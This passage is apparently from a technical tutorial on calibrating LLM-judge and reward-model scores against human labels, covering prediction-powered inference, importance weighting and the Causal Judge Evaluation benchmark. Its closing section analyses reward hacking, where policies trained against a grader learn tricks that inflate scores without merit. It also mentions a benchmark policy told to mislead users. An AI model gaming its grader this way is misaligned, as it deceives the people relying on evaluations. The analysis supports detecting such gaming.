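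Adding an offset to all of a prompt's scores does not change the part with $e_j - \bar e$, just as it does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. The part with $\bar r - \bar h$ penalises any gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating, so it determines the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect of this part by training two sizes of the language model Qwen3 with three versions of the loss. The first version used the correct average rating for each prompt, the second used averages shuffled between prompts, and the third left the averages out. They trained each version with five random seeds on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each, then tested it on 1,123 other prompts. The table gives the results for the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

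| Average ratings in training | Mean human rating of the top 30% | Same-prompt pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| Left out | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| Random selection, no model | 2.850 | |

Training on the correct averages improved the selected responses by about 0.11 to 0.12 points. The smaller model had similar gains, and both sizes improved with every seed. The model trained without averages was the best at ordering responses to the same prompt but selected worse responses across prompts. An ordinary reward-model benchmark would have ranked it first because it tests only same-prompt comparisons.

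Training on single responses doesn't help if the labels are relative. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the preferred response in each pair 1 and the other 0. Every prompt's average label was therefore one half, so the model learned to give every prompt the same average score. At the larger size, it selected responses with an average rating of 3.05, compared with 3.22 for a model trained on the actual ratings of the same pairs and 3.04 for a Bradley-Terry model.

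*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also compared the two approaches on the same HelpSteer2 responses and found that models trained on ratings performed much better than Bradley-Terry models. The comparison does not separate how models rank responses to the same prompt from how their scores compare across prompts, so the advantage may have little to do with offsets.

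Ratings are expensive, so Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced them with users' reactions in *WildReward*. They had the language model gpt-oss-120b classify the user message that followed each chatbot response in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In a preliminary sample, 82 per cent of these messages contained no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive. After searching for less explicit signs of satisfaction and dropping the neutral cases, they had about 186,000 responses labelled at four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

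Their reward model estimates the probability that a response's level $L$ exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is the expected level:

$$R = 1 + P(L>1) + P(L>2) + P(L>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. That score means the same thing on every prompt if the probabilities are right.

To test comparability across prompts, Peng and colleagues used 948 held-out responses that had received positive or negative reactions. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, regardless of prompt. WildReward clearly did better than reward models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because its training labels came from the same kind of classification as the test labels. On the HelpSteer selection task, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward's choices had an average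 human rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models.

Peng and colleagues also report a calibration error of 2.76 per cent for the probability that the better of two responses gets the higher score. An offset shared by both scores cancels when they are compared, so this low error doesn't show that individual scores are calibrated.

Users' reactions can also reflect something other than the quality of a response. Some users complained when a model correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints. A 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred the appropriate refusal in 90.4 per cent of test cases with this correction and 28.5 per cent without it. If the outcome of interest is acceptance by informed raters, calibration still requires a sample with human verdicts.

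### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. The comparisons form a graph, with each response as a point and a line between any two that someone has compared. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's responses form a separate cluster with its own free constant. Comparisons between prompts join these clusters. Once all the clusters are connected, only one constant remains for the whole dataset, and the intercept of a calibration map can absorb it.

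In 2024, Sun and colleagues argued that the theory of reward modelling does not require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. They also proved that comparisons across prompts can make annotations more accurate. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts differ more on average because average quality also varies from prompt to prompt.

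They give figures for normally distributed quality. With one combination of annotator skill and variation in quality, annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt 67.5 per cent of the time. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, the variance of the difference in quality doubles for randomly chosen pairs of responses to different prompts, and annotators' accuracy rises to 72.5 per cent.

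The proof assumes that, for the same difference in quality, annotators compare responses to different prompts as accurately as responses to the same prompt. That may not hold in practice, because choosing the better of two recipes for the same dish is a familiar task, while choosing between a recipe and a correction to a computer program requires a common standard. Asking "Which response would you rather have?" could lead people to choose the more interesting topic. "Which response does more of what its user asked for?" is closer to the kind of quality a reward model should measure. Even then, people may judge more harshly on subjects they know well, which would add a new offset to the labels. Developers can check for this by asking people to accept or reject some of the same responses individually, and testing whether the fitted scores predict acceptance equally well on different kinds of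 prompt.

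## Computing the value and its interval

With a fitted map, the direct method needs only the scores of the target policy's responses. In the example with 200 labels, suppose the same judge rates 5,000 responses from a new policy, and the shares of ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 per cent. The isotonic map predicts 0.275 for both 2 and 3, so the average prediction is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.275 + 0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.80 = 0.574$$

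Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would give 0.725, and Platt scaling gives 0.562. The isotonic map predicts a gain of 0.114 over the logging policy's value of 0.46. The reliability of that predicted gain depends mainly on which policy produced the responses that people labelled.

### Labels on the target policy's own responses

The safest case is a random sample of $n$ human labels on the target policy's own $N$ scored responses. The analyst averages the predictions over all the responses and adds the average residual on the labelled ones:

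$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(S_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\bigr)$$

Here $f^{(-i)}$ is a map fitted without the fold that contains response $i$. The added term estimates the target policy's mean residual, which is the error of the direct method. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as the number of labels grows, even if the map is wrong.

Suppose people label 100 of the new policy's 5,000 responses and accept 56. By chance, this sample has more high ratings than the full set, with 3, 7, 15, 30 and 45 responses rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The isotonic map predicts about 60 acceptances in the sample, so the mean residual is −0.04.

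| Map | Average prediction | Mean residual | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.53 |
| Rescaled rating | 0.73 | −0.21 | 0.52 |

The values from the two maps differ by 0.15 before the correction and by about 0.01 after it, which is much less than the standard error of about 0.045. Both corrected values are below 0.56, the plain average of the labels, because the correction adjusts for the surplus of high ratings in the labelled sample.

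Folds weren't needed here because the map was fitted to other labels, but they matter when the same labels both fit the map and correct it. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling preserve the mean of the labels they are fitted to, so a correction based on those labels would always be zero. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that the estimate still converges to the right value, but it can be biased when labels are few. Removing the bias completely requires using the map fitted without a fold to compute both that fold's residuals and the average prediction they correct. The formula above, from Landesberg and Narayan, uses the full map for the average prediction, which makes the estimate less noisy but no longer exactly unbiased.

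Intervals can still be unreliable when there are very few labels. In van der Laan and van der Laan's simulations with 20 labels, nominal 95 per cent intervals from isotonic calibration contained the true value only 81 to 87 per cent of the time. Leaving out each label in turn raised this to between 90.5 and 92.5 per cent, but widened the intervals and increased the typical error.

### Prediction-powered inference

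Machine-learning researchers introduced the name prediction-powered inference in 2023 for estimators of this kind, though statisticians had long used similar ones for missing data. The original version averages the predictions over the unlabelled responses only. For a fixed map and $N$ unlabelled responses, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(S))}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f(S))}{n}$$

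Averaging the labels alone gives a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, so when scored responses far outnumber labels, using the scores reduces the variance only if the residuals vary less than the outcomes. The table applies this to the logging policy's own value in the 200-label example, with enough scored responses to make the first term negligible.

| Predictions | Variance of residuals | Standard error with 200 labels |
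|---|---|---|
| None (labels alone) | 0.248 | 0.035 |
| Ratings from 1 to 5, unchanged | 1.228 | 0.078 |
| Ratings rescaled to 0 to 1 | 0.207 | 0.032 |
| Straight-line calibration | 0.199 | 0.032 |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.193 | 0.031 |

The rescaled ratings are almost 13 percentage points too high on average, yet they do nearly as well as the fitted maps because the correction removes any constant error. The unchanged ratings do worse because the correction can't fix the spread of the predictions. They range over four points while outcomes range over one, so the residuals mostly reflect variation in the ratings, and the standard error is more than twice that from the labels alone. The results in the two calibrated rows look slightly better than they should because the maps were fitted to the same labels.

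Leaving the labelled responses out of the average prediction can waste information. With 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled responses, the original estimator with the isotonic map has the same variance as an estimate from the labels alone. Averaging the predictions over all 400 responses reduces the variance by 11 per cent.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the score by a number $\lambda$ that minimises the estimated variance. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.72 for the rescaled ratings and 0.18 for the unchanged ones, and both then give the same precision as straight-line calibration. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that PPI++ and straight-line calibration are equivalent in large samples if $\lambda$ can take any value. The official software restricts $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1, which can make the estimate less precise when scores understate differences. An unrestricted version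 had a lower mean squared error in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and sample size.

With isotonic calibration, the estimate is provably approximately normal in large samples and has the smallest variance achievable with any non-decreasing map of the score. A constant map is non-decreasing and gives the average of the labels, so in large samples the variance is no larger than it would be using the labels alone. If the expected outcome rises with the score, no map of any shape gives a smaller variance. These results assume that the labelled responses are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so they don't cover labels from a different policy.

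### Judges that only pass or fail

If a judge only passes or fails responses, the analyst can instead correct its pass rate for its errors. Lee and colleagues' formula, given earlier, is a version of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which medical researchers have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With $q_1$ the share of acceptable responses that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of unacceptable ones that it fails, a policy with value $\theta$ has the pass rate

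$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = J\theta + (1-q_0), \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives Lee and colleagues' formula, $\hat\theta = (\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1)/\hat J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Dividing by $\hat J$ magnifies any error in the numerator. With a $J$ of 0.44, an error of 0.01 in the pass rate changes the estimate by 0.023. With a $J$ of 0.05, which Landesberg and Narayan found for a judge assessing whether code was correct, the same error changes the estimate by 0.2.

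Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference. For $N$ judged responses and $n$ separately labelled ones, the large-sample variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0) + \theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{n}\right]$$

In large samples, prediction-powered inference has provably strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. For yes-or-no outcomes, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ matches the most efficient estimator. In simulations, the efficient estimator generally did better than ordinary prediction-powered inference, and both did better than Rogan-Gladen.

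The differences can be large. Suppose the judge in the 200-label example passes responses it rates 4 or 5 and fails the rest. It passes 68 of the 92 accepted responses and fails 76 of the 108 rejected ones, so $J$ is 0.44.

| Method, with many judged responses | Standard error with 200 labels |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.035 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.072 |
| Prediction-powered, raw verdicts | 0.037 |
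| Prediction-powered, calibrated verdicts | 0.032 |

Rogan-Gladen does far worse than using the labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, and discards the overall acceptance rate of 92 out of 200, which is itself an estimate of the value. Raw verdicts also do slightly worse than the labels alone. Calibration replaces "pass" with 0.68 and "fail" with 0.24, the acceptance rates in the two groups, and keeps most of the benefit of the five-point scale.

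Landesberg and Narayan compared their calibration method with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Rogan-Gladen had a typical error of 0.061 at its best threshold, compared with 0.004 for calibration, and its intervals were about nine times as wide. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. Rogan-Gladen is still useful when the labelled sample has a different acceptance rate from the target policy, because the judge's error rates may stay the same when the acceptance rate changes.

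### Labels from the logging policy only

Often the labels come only from the logging policy, and the target policy has fresh responses with scores. The analyst can still add the average residual, but it now describes the wrong policy:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \pi} f(S_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \pi_0}\bigl(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\bigr)$$

With enough data, the remaining error is the difference between the two policies' mean residuals, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon]$. The logging policy's mean residual is already close to zero after fitting, so the correction can reduce a small bias caused by fitting the map, but it cannot replace mean transport. If the new policy's true value were 0.53, another 10,000 labels from the logging policy would narrow the interval but leave the estimate at about 0.57.

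Jin and Syrgkanis's replay method also averages predicted outcomes over fresh responses, but its predictor uses the whole prompt and response. If, as they assume, the choice of model affects the outcome only through the text, a predictor that is correct for all the replayed texts has a mean residual of zero under every policy. A map from a score to a predicted outcome doesn't have this guarantee, because many different texts can have the same score and each policy produces them in different proportions.

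### Logs without fresh responses

If nobody can run the target policy, the logging policy's responses have to stand in for it. Both terms then need the importance weights $w_i = \pi(y_i \mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)$:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,f(S_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L} w_i\,\bigl(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of scored responses in the log, and $L$ is the random sample of them that people labelled. With correct weights, the first term estimates the target policy's average prediction and the second term estimates its average residual, so the estimate does not depend on mean transport. If fresh responses from the target policy are also available, the unweighted average of their predictions can replace the first term, which gives the doubly robust estimator. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of responses, which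 usually makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias.

Weights based on the ratings alone don't provide the same protection. In the example, the new policy gets a rating of 5 twice as often as the logging policy and a rating of 1 half as often. Weighting the 200 labels by these ratios also gives 0.574, because the calculation still relies on people accepting the same share of responses at each rating under both policies.

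### Why intervals come out too narrow

The simplest interval for the direct method treats the map as known and accounts only for sampling variation in the target policy's responses. In the example, the predictions for the 5,000 responses have a standard deviation of 0.233, so the standard error is $0.233/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.0033$ and the 95 per cent interval is 0.567 to 0.580.

But the map is estimated from only 200 labels. It predicts 0.80 for a rating of 5, which 40 per cent of the new policy's responses receive. That prediction is based on 40 of the labels and has a standard error of 0.063. Combining the errors in all four predicted rates gives a standard error of 0.034 and an interval from about 0.51 to 0.64, ten times as wide as the earlier one. Scoring five million responses instead of 5,000 would hardly narrow it.

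The fold jackknife estimates this extra uncertainty by refitting the map. The analyst splits the labels into $K$ folds, removes one fold at a time, refits the map and recomputes the value. If $\hat V^{(-k)}$ is the value without fold $k$ and $\bar V$ is the average of these values, the variance due to the map is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{map}} = \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat V^{(-k)} - \bar V\bigr)^2$$

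Suppose the five folds give estimates of 0.552, 0.594, 0.570, 0.561 and 0.592. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.033. The total variance is the square of this standard error plus the variance from sampling the responses.

With five folds, the estimated variance depends on only five numbers. If the estimates behave like normal data, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side will contain the true value about 88 per cent of the time. The jackknife also leaves the estimate unchanged, so any bias from fitting the map remains.

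The refitting bootstrap repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. Landesberg and Narayan recommend these steps:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the data for each prompt together.
2. Refit the map on the labelled responses in the draw. If there are fewer than 30, draw again.
3. Recompute the value, including the correction from held-out residuals.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the values as the interval.

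Keeping all responses to a prompt together preserves the similarity between them. If the labels and the target responses come from different sets of prompts, the analyst should resample each set separately. Neither the jackknife nor the bootstrap accounts for a failure of mean transport, because refitting a map on the logging policy's labels provides no information about the target policy's residuals.

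To compare two policies, the analyst should subtract their values within each bootstrap draw, because both depend on the same map. In the example, the new policy's estimated gain over the logging policy is 0.114. Errors in the map affect both policies similarly, so they contribute a standard error of only 0.015 to this gain. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.046.

### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

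Landesberg and Narayan tested these methods on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, after dropping 39 for which they could not compute reliable probabilities. Five policies answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction, which served as the logging policy
- the same model and instruction with a different random seed, called the clone
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with an instruction to imagine parallel universes and give the response that would most improve the user's life
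- a policy with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5's rating from 0 to 100, rescaled to between 0 and 1, was the outcome. Both models received the same grading prompt. The benchmark contains no human judgements, so it tests whether the cheaper model's scores can be used to estimate GPT-5's average rating. Landesberg and Narayan ran 13 estimators on 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 labels for 5 to 100 per cent of them, and used 50 random seeds for each combination.

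The table gives averages over all these settings. The errors in value exclude the misleading policy, while the ranking results include it.

| Method | Typical error in value | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge score | 0.083 | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Direct, map from score | 0.022 | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Direct, map from score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% | 89.5% |
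| Importance weighting, raw weights | 0.160 | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| Importance weighting, stabilised weights | 0.025 | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 78.3% | 46.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and length | 0.026 | 94.1% | 87.7% |

Calibration improved the estimated levels far more than the rankings. Calibrating on the score alone reduced the typical error by almost three quarters but raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by less than one percentage point. Adding response length improved the rankings more but made the levels slightly less accurate.

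The ranking task was also easier than these percentages suggest. Four of the ten pairs include the policy designed to mislead. If a method always gets those four right, 90.9 per cent overall means 85 per cent on the other six, and 94.4 per cent means 91 per cent. One of those six compares the logging policy with its clone, which is the same policy, so only chance determines which had the higher average in this sample.

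Intervals around the average judge score never contained the true value for the four ordinary policies. They were very narrow and centred on the wrong values. Landesberg and Narayan note that Chen and colleagues also observed 0 per cent coverage when they ignored a judge's bias. For the calibrated direct method, coverage depended on how the interval treated the calibration map.

| Interval for the direct method | Coverage (target 95%) | Actual spread of errors, in stated standard errors, with 5% labelled |
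|---|---|---|
| Map treated as known | 15–52% | 9.0 |
| Fold jackknife | 70–89% | 3.1 |
| Refitting bootstrap with residual correction | 93–99% | 1.0 |

A correct standard error would give 1.0 in the last column. When the intervals treated the map as known and only 5 per cent of responses had labels, the spread of the actual errors was about nine times what the standard errors implied. The bootstrap corrected this for policies similar to the logging policy. The calibration labels come from the logging policy, but the paper does not clearly state which policy's residuals the benchmark added. Only residuals from the target policies would correct a failure of mean transport.

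In van der Laan and van der Laan's test on human preferences, nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the full-sample win rate 90.9 per cent of the time with 100 labels and straight-line calibration. They calculated the intervals using a formula that accounts for the fitted map, rather than using a bootstrap. The labels were a random sample of each target model's own comparisons, so the result supports the interval calculation but does not show whether a map can be reused on another policy.

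Landesberg and Narayan also ran a smaller experiment in which unit tests decided whether code was correct. The typical error of GPT-4o-mini's raw scores was 0.048. Calibration reduced it to 0.039 with 49 labels, 0.033 with 97 and 0.019 with 244. These figures cover only the two policies that passed a check of their residuals, and both had almost the same pass rate as the logging policy, about 87 per cent. The judge's scores added little, because using the logging policy's average label as the estimate for both policies would give errors of roughly 0.047, 0.034 and 0.021 at the same label counts.

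### Why weighting failed

Importance weighting put policies in the right order less often than guessing would. Landesberg and Narayan computed the weights by feeding each recorded response to the target model and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. They then measured how evenly the weights were spread using the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

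The effective sample size is $n$ when all weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight dominates. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was 0.7 per cent of the sample, or about 35 responses. For the clone, it was only 26 per cent, although the clone's weights should all be 1. The computed probabilities were therefore unreliable even when the policies did not differ.

To stabilise the weights, Landesberg and Narayan used isotonic regression to predict each weight from the judge's score, once with a rising curve and once with a falling one. They then averaged these two predictions and the constant 1, in proportions chosen to minimise the estimated variance. The effective sample size rose to between 82 and 99 per cent, but ranking accuracy rose only from 38.3 to 47.1 per cent.

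They attribute this to poor coverage. Evenly spread weights do not help if the log contains few responses like those the target policy would give. They count a response as typical of the target policy if its average log-probability per token is in the range that covers 90 per cent of that policy's own responses. The share of logged responses in this range was 80 per cent for the clone, 49 per cent for the parallel-universe policy, 26 per cent for the misleading one and 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. They recommend against relying on logs alone when the share is below 70 per cent.

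Their lower bound on the standard error of importance weighting is

$$\mathrm{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of the target and logging policies' responses in a chosen region, $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes for a given response there, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within the region. Landesberg and Narayan report that the combined penalty was 24 to 61 times for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. Coverage seems to account for little of this. For the parallel-universe policy, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only $0.9/\sqrt{0.494} = 1.3$, but the reported penalty is 60.5, so nearly all of it must come from the mismatch within the region.

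The bound applies to correct weights, whereas the problem with the stabilised weights is simply that they vary too little. With an effective sample size of 95 per cent, their standard deviation is only about 0.22 around an average of 1, so the estimate for every policy is close to the unweighted average for the logging policy. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the weights can't move the estimate more than 0.022 from that average. This would also explain why stabilised weighting had a small typical error, 0.025, but could not rank the policies. Estimates close to the logging policy's value are nearly right for policies of similar quality but contain almost no information about which policy is better.

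The doubly robust estimator did well because it was nearly the direct method. In the benchmark, its correction weighted the difference between two predictions, one from the full map and one from the map fitted without the response's fold, instead of the difference between GPT-5's label and the prediction. The two predictions are usually close, so the stabilised version stayed near the average over fresh responses. Extreme raw weights could still turn these small differences into large errors.

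Even with exact probabilities, importance weighting would still be inaccurate for long responses. In a simulation with known probabilities, Landesberg and Narayan lengthened the text from 25 to 400 tokens. For medium and large differences between policies, the share of logged responses typical of the target fell from more than 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the typical error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01 at every length. The outcome depended only on the first token, so the simulation tests the weights but not whether a map would still hold on a new policy's responses.

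### Dividing a budget between labels and scores

An analyst with a fixed budget has to choose between more human labels and more scored responses. The variance of a calibrated estimate is approximately

$$\frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{n}$$

for $N$ scored responses and $n$ labels, where $a$ measures how much the predictions vary and $b$ how much uncertainty one label leaves in the map. If a scored response costs $c_S$ and a label $c_Y$, the total cost is $c_S N + c_Y n$. At the best split, one more dollar reduces the variance equally whether it buys scores or labels:

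$$\frac{a}{c_S N^2} = \frac{b}{c_Y n^2} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{b}{a}}$$

At this split, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the budget. An analyst can run a pilot, estimate both parts of the variance with a jackknife or bootstrap, and buy more labels if their share of the variance exceeds their share of the budget.

In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, a GPT-5 label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the map contributed about 90 per cent of the variance, which implies $b/a$ was 0.45. The best ratio of labels to scored responses was therefore about 17 per cent, more than three times the 5 per cent used. With 5,000 prompts and the same 5 per cent ratio, the method still ordered 98.7 per cent of pairs correctly and cut the cost of evaluating all five policies from \$55 to about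 \$4. Those costs exclude the samples needed to test the map on each policy.

A human label costs far more than a model score. In the 200-label example, $a$ is 0.054 and $b$ is 0.233 for the new policy. If a scored response costs half a cent and a human label costs one dollar, the best ratio under the formula is about 15 labels per 100 scored responses. A budget of \$500 then buys about 480 labels and 3,300 scored responses, which gives a standard error of 0.022.

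Labelling 500 of the new policy's responses and ignoring the judge would give the same standard error for the same money, without relying on mean transport. Combining labels on the new policy's responses with the judge's scores would reduce the standard error to 0.020, if people accept the same share of responses at each rating as before. So for a single target policy, there is little reason to spend a new labelling budget on the logging policy's responses.

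The case for a shared map is much stronger with many policies. If ten policies like the new one share a budget of \$500, the scoring cost per prompt is ten times as high, and the best split is about 450 logging-policy labels and 970 scored responses per policy. Each value then has a standard error of 0.024. If the budget were instead split into \$50 per policy and used to label each policy's own responses, the standard error would be about 0.064, even with the help of the scores. The smaller error is useful only if the map is right on average for each of the ten policies.

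## Why the map can fail on a new policy

A calibration map describes how often people accepted the logging policy's responses at each score. A new policy can differ from the logging policy in three ways that affect the map:

- It gets different scores, but people accept the same share of responses at each score.
- People accept a different share of responses at the same score, because the responses differ in length, style or errors that the judge misses.
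- It gets scores outside the range of the labelled ones.

The first change is harmless if the map is right at every score the new policy gets. In the earlier example, the new policy had more ratings of 4 and 5 than the logging policy. The isotonic map would still estimate the new policy's value correctly if, at each rating, people accepted the same share of responses from both policies. A map that is right only on average for the logging policy can still be wrong for the new one. The Platt curve's overestimate at a rating of 3 cancelled against its errors at other ratings in the labelled sample, but it would not cancel for a policy that mostly gets 3s.

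### Same prompts and scores, different acceptance rates

Suppose an old and a new policy answer the same prompts, and a judge gives half of each policy's responses a 4 and the other half a 5. Some responses cite sources that don't exist, and the new policy invents sources more often. The judge can't check sources, but the human raters can, and they accept 90 per cent of the sound responses and 10 per cent of those with invented sources.

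| Rating | Invented sources, logging policy | Accepted, logging policy | Invented sources, new policy | Accepted, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.82 | 35% | 0.62 |

A map fitted on the logging policy predicts outcome probabilities of 0.70 and 0.82. Both policies have the same distribution of scores, so the map gives each a value of 0.76, but the new policy's true value is 0.56. The analyst cannot detect this error from the scores alone.

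Neither the judge nor the raters changed their standards. If $k$ is the type of response, the acceptance rate at a score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y \mid S=s] = \sum_k P_\pi(k \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, k]$$

People's reaction to each type, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,k]$, is the same for both policies, but the mix of types at a given score, $P_\pi(k \mid s)$, depends on the policy.

Landesberg and Narayan call this transport failure, to distinguish it from a change in the prompts. They split the mean residual into two parts. With $\mu_\pi(s)$ for the target policy's true acceptance rate at score $s$ and $\mu_0(s)$ for the logging policy's,

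$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y - f(S)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mu_\pi(S) - \mu_0(S)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mu_0(S) - f(S)]$$

More labels from the logging policy shrink the second part, the error in fitting the map, but not the first. In the benchmark, where every policy answered the same prompts, the map transferred well to the logging policy's clone, the larger model and the policy with the parallel-universe instruction. For the policy told to mislead users, the map overestimated the average outcome (GPT-5's rating) by 0.31. A policy built to be bad is an extreme test, so the size of this error is weak evidence about ordinary model updates.

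Response length is a more common cause. In the earlier example, people accepted 80 per cent of the short responses rated 4 and 40 per cent of the long ones. If half of the logging policy's responses with that rating are long, the map predicts an acceptance rate of 0.60. If 90 per cent of the new policy's responses with that rating are long, the true rate is 0.44. Adding length to the map fixes this error, provided the labelled sample contains enough long responses. It doesn't correct for traits the analyst hasn't thought to measure, such as flattery. Landesberg and Narayan give flattery as an example of something that cheap judges score highly but users don't value.

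### Scores outside the labelled range

Suppose the labelled responses have reward-model scores between −2 and 3, and people accepted 85 per cent of those near the top. A fifth of a new policy's responses score 6. Isotonic regression is flat beyond the last labelled score, so it predicts 0.85 for these responses. A Platt curve with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4 predicts 0.88 at a score of 3 and 0.99 at 6. With no labels above 3, we can't check either prediction at 6.

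Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, which limits the error in the estimate. If the isotonic prediction is wrong for a fifth of the responses, the true value could be up to 0.17 lower than the estimate or 0.03 higher. The analyst can report that range without assuming anything about the unlabelled region. A rating from 1 to 5 can't fall outside the scale, but a rating that the logging policy rarely received causes much the same problem.

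### Optimising a policy against the scorer

The hardest case is when developers train a policy to get high scores from a grader and then use the same grader to estimate the policy's value. Training encourages responses that score highly, whether they are good or the grader overrates them.

To see when this breaks the map, suppose the score is merit plus grader error, $S = Q + B$, and that under the logging policy the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. Under the best map, a one-point difference in score then predicts a half-point difference in merit. The table applies this map to three new policies, with all gains in points of a human rating.

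| What training improved | Gain in merit | Gain in grader error | Gain in score | Gain predicted by the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly grader error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The map is right for the second policy, but it underrates the first and overrates the third, so it wrongly ranks the third above the first. In general, the map overstates a gain when grader error makes up a larger share of the increase in score than of the logging policy's variance in scores. For a given gain in merit, the overstatement grows with the increase in grader error, so it is largest for the policies that exploit the grader most.

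Selection alone doesn't have to cause this. If a developer draws several responses to each prompt from the logging policy and keeps the one with the highest score, the choice depends only on the scores, so a response that wins with a score of 3 is no worse than other responses to that prompt with a score of 3. The same holds in theory for the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises departures from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Its ideal solution is

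$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, this changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of responses at that score. The mix of prompts at a score can still change, with the effects described earlier for prompt offsets.

Selecting responses by score moves a policy towards scores that have few or no examples in the labelled sample. Suppose one in 1,000 of the logging policy's responses contains a trick that earns a higher score than any ordinary response, and people accept only 20 per cent of these. A random sample of 200 labels has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses to each prompt, the selected response has a 63 per cent chance of containing the trick. If people accept 85 per cent of the other selected responses, the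 new policy's true value is 0.44, but an isotonic map that is flat at 0.85 overstates it by 0.41.

Training can change the responses more than selection does, because a network that has learned a trick on one prompt may use it on many others, including in responses with ordinary scores. When it does, the mix of responses at each score changes too.

This makes it impossible to measure hacked behaviour from the hacked grader's scores alone. In the table above, the second and third policies have the same score gain, but one has improved more than twice as much as the other. A sudden jump in scores is a good reason to collect human labels. A second grader can provide another warning if its errors differ from the first one's, but a trick that fools both can't be detected from their scores.

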